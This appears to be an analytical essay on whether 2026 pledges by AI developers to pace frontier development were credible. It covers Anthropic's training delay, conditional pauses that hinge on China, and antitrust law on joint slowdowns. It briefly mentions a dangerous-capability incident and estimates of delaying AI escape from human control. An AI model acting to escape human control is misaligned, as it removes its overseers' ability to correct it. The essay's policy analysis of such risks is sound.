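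An older OpenAI promise may have applied in July. In its safety policy, the company promises to stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of danger, and not to resume until its controls have improved. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have crossed that threshold, and OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. The company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has reached the critical level, so rivals cannot tell whether it kept this promise.

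The two leading companies released stronger models in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate.

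None of the companies had promised to hold these models back, so they broke no commitment by releasing them. The releases also don't show that the companies were ignoring the calls to slow down, because developers take months to train and test a frontier model, and a November release mostly reflects decisions they made before September. Still, the models released that autumn gave rivals no reason to relax.

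### Two proposals on the same day

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits over time, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, whose weaknesses an earlier section described.

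The proposal is more specific than Altman's reply in September because it describes a kind of limit and a condition for exceeding it. It is still an invitation, since OpenAI would have no obligations until the others agreed, and the limits had yet to be negotiated.

Amodei published his second essay on the same day. He wanted Congress to pass a law for companies at or near the frontier, which would require them to assess risks before training and internal use, submit to testing, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" on using new models to build their successors, and would block a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards. He then listed steps that Anthropic was taking on its own:

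- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable.
- It had put off the initial training of its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first improve security and alignment.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff from its capability teams to alignment, security and related work, on top of dozens who had already moved.
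- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse.

None of these steps depended on a rival, which sets them apart from nearly everything else companies said in 2026. Parekh notes that Amodei called them experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end any of them without breaking its word, but it gives something up while they last.

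#### How much Anthropic gave up

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month gap. The AI Futures Project, however, estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, since Anthropic's next generation may arrive six weeks late while its other research continues almost unaffected. A rival should care mainly about how far the delay sets back the company's abilities.

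The staff transfers are harder to dismiss because, according to Parekh, they include several of Anthropic's most senior capability researchers, and such people are scarce. A company that wanted to race in secret would not move its best researchers to other work, although it could bring them back quickly.

Other steps may have come at a convenient moment, as the Soviet test moratorium of 1958 did. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the initial training of some new models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A second reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay were a sham. METR's evaluators, who already work inside Anthropic, could settle the question by confirming that no large training run began in November. The pause in releases also became public three weeks after the company had released its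 strongest model.

The 14-day wait is the clearest case of a company holding back until others join. Amodei thinks the law should start with a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control and makes no progress during the waits, six waits of 14 days would delay that escape by 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

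Anthropic's unconditional offer is 14 days, compared with the 90 it would accept under a law that bound everyone. Häggström thinks this is indefensible, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. His argument is one side of the dispute over stopping alone. A rival can't easily tell from the gap what kind of developer Anthropic is, because one would expect roughly the same gap from a conditional cooperator that doubts the others will follow and from a racer that wants to look cooperative while giving up little.

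Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day, so evaluators could enforce the wait only by distinguishing that work from other uses, which may be hard. For example, a tool that the model writes to help researchers monitor training could also help them train faster, and Anthropic would have to decide which purpose it served.

### The condition that China join

In the second essay, Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would judge whether its beliefs had changed, and Holden Karnofsky has described the strong pressure on a company in that position to reach the convenient answer.

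Six days later Amodei was more favourable to a pause. "If there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", he wrote on December 6, then "yes, we should do it". In the full remark, printed in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), he called the chances of such a pause very low, especially of keeping it in place for long, but said that "we should try" anyway. He also opposed a pause by the American industry alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

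The two statements are compatible if Amodei's main objection to a pause was that China would carry on. They still differ in emphasis, and a rival would want to know which one describes Anthropic's policy. In December Amodei named a rival that must take part, which makes his remark more precise than the June pledge in that respect. But the remark is also weaker, because he said only what "we" should do and may have meant the whole country, whereas in June the company forecast what it would do itself.

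A conditional pledge costs little if the speaker expects the condition to fail. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 5% chance that China will join, a promise to pause if China does has an expected cost of $500 million. A company determined to race that put the chance near zero could make the same promise at almost no expected cost. Amodei deserves some credit for stating his low estimate openly, because a company that only wanted to sound cooperative would have had no reason to draw attention to it.

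China's foreign ministry responded on December 8. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "a global governance framework based on broad consensus" and for measures to keep AI from getting out of control, but she did not offer to pause Chinese development if the Americans paused theirs. Trump had rejected calls for a pause on the grounds that restrictions would give China an advantage. Anthropic's condition requires China's participation, China wants a global framework, and that framework would need the support of Trump, who thinks restraint would help China. Conditional pledges are always at risk of this kind of deadlock, but here neither government had made even a conditional pledge.

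Amodei thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt controls and use security measures and export limits to hold China back, while China would restrict its own AI out of fear for the Communist Party's power. Both sides would then slow down without having to trust each other. But when a company also urges Washington to restrict China's access to chips, China has more reason to doubt its offer of a joint pause.

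### Whether anyone changed course

Set side by side, the statements that would have slowed development most were the ones that cost least to make.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or action | Did it depend on others? | Cost when made | What rivals could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees ask for tools to slow AI | Yes, on the US government | Almost none | Who signed |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses some training | No | Up to two weeks of the affected work | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
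| September 12 | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators | No | Some secrecy | Whether the evaluators arrived |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for joint limits on pace | Yes, on companies and governments | None yet | Nothing yet |
| September 12 | Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree with him | They set no terms | None | Nothing |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | No | Low | Whether auditors gain access |
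| November 30 | OpenAI proposes shared limits | Yes, on other companies | None yet | Published perplexity figures, once comparable |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays training and moves staff | No | Moderate, though disputed | Evaluators could confirm it |
| December 6 | Amodei backs a pause that includes China | Yes, on China | None yet | Nothing yet |

Cases of one company slowing because another had are hard to find. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's delay became public on the same day, so neither can have been a reply to the other. When OpenAI disclosed its perplexity figures, Anthropic responded by publishing its own within two weeks, but this was an exchange of information, and neither company slowed down as part of it.

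The accord was the closest that developers came to matching a rival's step. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, five other companies accepted some form of outside evaluation, though probably more because of Trump's invitation than Anthropic's example. Accepting outside evaluation in principle is also easier than hosting six outside evaluators.

Amodei believes that companies also influence one another more quietly, through recruitment. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads and that its lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then copy Anthropic's racing along with its good practices. Recruitment may well spread safety practices, since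 they help a company hire, but it seems less likely to spread slower development, which many ambitious researchers would count against an employer.

### Whose interests the calls served

From the beginning, critics suspected that companies were calling for a slowdown because it was good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and was preparing a share sale in which it claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was worried but "not concerned enough to delay" the sale. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

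A joint slowdown may preserve the companies' ranking, which would benefit the leader more than the follower. Suppose that when both slow, the leader in the stag hunt gets 4.5 and the follower 3.5, instead of 4 each. The leader then needs only 57% confidence that the follower will slow, while the follower needs 80% confidence that the leader will. The leader's promise becomes more credible because keeping it serves the leader's own interest, but the follower becomes less willing to accept the deal. If the follower's payoff fell below 3, it would race whatever the leader did.

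Critics who identify the leader's motive have given a reason to renegotiate the terms, perhaps by letting those behind catch up first, but not a reason to think the leader would cheat.

The share sale also makes the warnings less credible, because talk of world-changing danger can advertise how powerful a product is, and the company gains from that whether or not anyone slows down. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. To the extent that the September essay was advertising, it gives a rival no evidence that the company would slow down.

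The timing of later events counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and Amodei announced the delay and the staff transfers eleven days later, when the company already had its money. OpenAI talked about danger and postponed its sale, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. But Anthropic did wait until after its sale to announce its most expensive restraint, and new shareholders might have paid less had they known of it.

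Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but in early trading on November 30 they were up about 8% at $98.85. If shareholders had thought the company was giving up a large part of its lead, the price should have dropped. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with the steps having low costs for the company than ruinous ones.

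A company might also call for restraint to head off harsher rules. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, with midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders campaigning for a forced pause. Amodei's proposals in November don't fit this explanation well. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued. A company seeking lenient rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

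Karpf's most useful objection is that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company have nothing comparable behind them. If Karpf is right, a rival should care less about whether Amodei is sincere than about what would happen to Anthropic if he were not.

### The limits of a short record

Only one promise came due in the less than three months between Amodei's first essay and his December remark. Anthropic said it would admit evaluators, and it did. Nobody can judge whether Anthropic will keep its 14-day wait until it next trains a model that advances the frontier. The conditional pledges are further from being tested, because their conditions have not been met and may never be.

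Outsiders also cannot easily tell which delays were voluntary. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to postpone the full release of another. Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay, but other factors may have made the delay easier. One of StanislavKrym's readers guessed that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If so, a six-week delay was less risky in November than it would have been in the spring.

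Suppose a rival initially saw an even chance that Anthropic was a conditional cooperator. To reach the two-thirds confidence that the stag hunt requires, it would need evidence at least twice as likely to come from a cooperator as from a racer. If 80% of cooperators would take steps like Anthropic's, and 50% of racers would too because the steps require fairly little sacrifice, the rival's confidence would rise to 62%, just short of the threshold. If only 30% of racers would, it would rise to 73%. The result therefore depends on how much Anthropic actually gives up by taking these steps, which it knows far better than its rivals do.

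January should provide better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along. Starting training on schedule would be weak evidence either way, because a racer might do so, and so might a conditional cooperator whose rivals had not slowed. An extension would be stronger evidence, especially if evaluators confirmed it and a competitor was about to take the lead.

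## What competition law lets rival developers promise each other

If AI companies could sign a contract with each other, they would have less need to interpret rivals' training delays and staff transfers. The contract could name the parties, define the work they must stop, appoint an auditor and set a forfeit large enough to deter even a developer determined to race. But an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may be illegal in the United States, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. If so, a developer that broke its promise could probably keep the money it had agreed to forfeit.

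### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning automatically and whatever the motive. The Justice Department can prosecute these as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

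Felstead argues that courts could automatically condemn a joint pause because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output automatically. The Court made an exception for the limits on televised college football in that case, because sports teams need some joint rules to have a competition at all, but it still struck the limits down after reviewing them. AI developers can build models without one another, so they would struggle to argue for the same exception.

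Courts might strike down an agreement between AI developers to pause even under case-by-case review. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and held that judges may ask only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. The argument that developers should pause because racing to build AI is too dangerous sounds much like the society's defence.

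Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But harm to third parties doesn't distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Developers would probably do better to argue that customers cannot judge for themselves whether a model is safe, so shared tests help them choose and encourage companies to compete on safety. This is a good defence of an agreement to test models and publish the results, but it does little to justify an agreement to stop training them.

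The legal risk also depends on how a pause is designed. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if they all sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. He points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement.

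Other lawyers are less worried. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts whether competitors that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed an exemption. Several thought ordinary case-by-case review could handle genuine safety cooperation, though many also wanted guidance from the authorities. One argued, however, that *Professional Engineers* may bar courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The published answers cite no case in which a court let competitors slow innovation for safety.

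In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He and Felstead could both be right, because joint safety work includes sharing test results and warning one another about attacks, and neither activity restricts any company's output.

Even an uncertain legal risk can discourage developers from slowing together. Suppose joint restraint exposes each developer to an expected 0.5 in damages and legal costs, which reduces its payoff from 4 to 3.5. A conditional cooperator then needs to be 80% confident that its rival will slow, up from two thirds. If the expected cost is between 1 and 2, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. These figures assume that developers pay only if both slow down, which is roughly right for private lawsuits because customers have to show that they lost something.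 Antitrust law therefore has the opposite effect of a forfeit, because developers pay more if they keep their promises than if they break them.

### When a public statement invites a rival to collude

A company can also get into legal trouble before there is any agreement. In 2004, Valassis and News America were the only two major publishers of the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers, and they had been fighting a price war. On a conference call with investors, the chief executive of Valassis said that the company would stop trying to win back its former market share and would quote higher prices to News America's customers. Valassis would watch how News America responded and would resume the price war if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers.

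The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated these remarks as an invitation to collude. It did not allege that News America had accepted, and the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies requires an agreement. The FTC relied instead on a separate law against "unfair methods of competition", which also covers attempts. It acknowledged that companies have good reasons to discuss strategy with investors, but alleged that Valassis had given details that served no legitimate purpose, knowing its rival would hear them. Valassis settled in 2006 and agreed not to issue such invitations again, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

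Anthropic's June pledge has some of the same features. It was public, it depended on what competitors did, and those competitors were certain to read it. An agreement to slow development would also limit what customers can buy, much as an agreement to raise prices makes them pay more.

But Anthropic was proposing a policy that would need help from the public and governments, so it had an obvious reason to address them as well as its rivals. Its statement also gave no date, quantity or list of competitors, and its condition depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. Valassis, by contrast, told its only major rival what it would charge and what would make it change course. The FTC would therefore find it much harder to show that Anthropic's statement served no purpose except to reach an agreement.

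A more credible pledge would be legally riskier. Suppose a developer announced that it had stopped all large training runs for a month and would resume unless OpenAI and Google stopped too. This is the trial pause Geoffrey Irving recommends, with the rivals named. It closely resembles what Valassis did when it moved first, watched its competitor, and threatened to resume. The developer could reduce the risk by leaving its rivals out of the announcement, but it would lose the threat that gives a rival determined to race a reason to join.

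The penalty for inviting rivals to collude is fairly small if nobody accepts, but the risk grows if rivals respond. The FTC imposed no fine on Valassis for its unaccepted invitation, and customers cannot sue under the law the FTC used.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and they cite no internal documents.

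According to Stan, the plaintiffs also cite a sequence of statements as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk of working together and did so anyway. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier.

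The public replies are weak evidence of an agreement because Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not say what their companies would do. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, but its weight depends on whether the companies were discussing how fast to go or only how to make their models safer. The stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November would also help the defence.

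The companies' most natural defence is that they made no promises, which would confirm to rivals that the September statements bound no one. A company worried about such lawsuits will also word its next pledge more vaguely, and a rival may mistake this legal caution for reluctance to slow down.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own, and the right of all of them to ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

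### Lawful ways to make a promise

| Route | What the companies could do | What it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Each sets its own limits without agreeing them with rivals | Only the company that wrote the policy, until it changes it |
| Justice Department review | Ask about a proposed agreement before starting it | The companies that sign, if the agreement is lawful |
| Joint petitioning | Lobby together for regulation | Nobody, unless the government acts |
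| Antitrust exemption | Sign an agreement that courts would enforce | The companies that sign |
| Legislation | Obey a common limit | Every company the law covers, willing or not |

A safety policy that a developer adopts separately from its rivals can still carry legal penalties if the developer breaks it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer could still drop a restraint that a rival was relying on.

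Under the Justice Department's review procedure, companies describe a planned agreement and the department replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The department can later change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The *Buist* plaintiffs could have sued even if the companies had obtained such a letter. But a joint request would have to specify what each company was willing to sign, so rivals would learn more from it than from another speech. A company determined to keep racing could join the request expecting the department to object, but the department might not, leaving the company with an agreement it didn't want.

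One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. A 2004 federal statute limits the damages such an organisation may have to pay if it registers with the authorities, but it does not give the participating companies that protection. A standards body is therefore better suited to agreeing on tests than on when all developers should stop.

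Companies have wide freedom to lobby together, even for rules that would harm their competitors, but they may not jointly stop work to pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. By the same reasoning, AI companies could ask Congress for a mandatory slowdown but could not agree to halt training until Congress acted. The researchers behind the proposed strike may have more freedom than their employers because antitrust law largely exempts workers in a labour dispute, though a court might doubt that a strike over the speed of AI research is a labour dispute.

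Informal government support does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up prices with the knowledge of federal officials. The White House accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they also agreed among themselves to slow down.

A developer that does not want to slow down could use antitrust law as an excuse. Rivals can judge that excuse by whether the developer has taken the steps the law already allows. Anthropic needed no waiver when it decided to delay its own training, and a developer needs none to admit outside evaluators.

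### The European test

European Union law explicitly forbids competitors from agreeing to limit "technical development" unless the agreement meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. An agreement that fails any of these conditions is void, so a developer could not enforce it against a rival.

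Two earlier cases suggest how the test might apply to AI. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because less pollution would benefit society as a whole. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A ban on releasing AI models that fail a shared safety test looks more like the washing machine agreement, while a general limit on how fast developers may improve their models looks more like the carmakers' agreement, although the limit's purpose would be to reduce danger.

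The European Commission may be hard to persuade. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the Commission's top antitrust official sees competition as a protection against AI's dangers.

### What Washington has done since September

American officials mostly reacted with suspicion to the companies' request for an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but he leads the agency that brought the Valassis case, so a cautious company would take his view seriously. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports similar criticism from the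 administration. It describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver.

Law360 reported that at least one senior American official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Earlier in the year, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into how competitors may collaborate. Felstead hopes any new guidelines will explain when a pause would qualify for case-by-case review. Such guidelines would help companies plan but would not bind private plaintiffs.

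Congress has shown some interest in an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, but the *Buist* plaintiffs pointed out in September that Congress had not enacted any exemption. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

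By early December, lawmakers were putting more effort into direct regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

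If Congress passed any of these bills, a developer would no longer have to trust its rivals' promises about the models the law covered. Complying would not count as a conspiracy, because developers would be obeying the government. But blocking dangerous models is different from limiting the pace of research, and American law would not make a Chinese developer slow its work in China. Developers that wanted a joint limit on pace would still need a law that set one or an exemption that let them agree on it.

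Verification is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Because the government set the requirement, each company can comply without making an agreement with its competitors.
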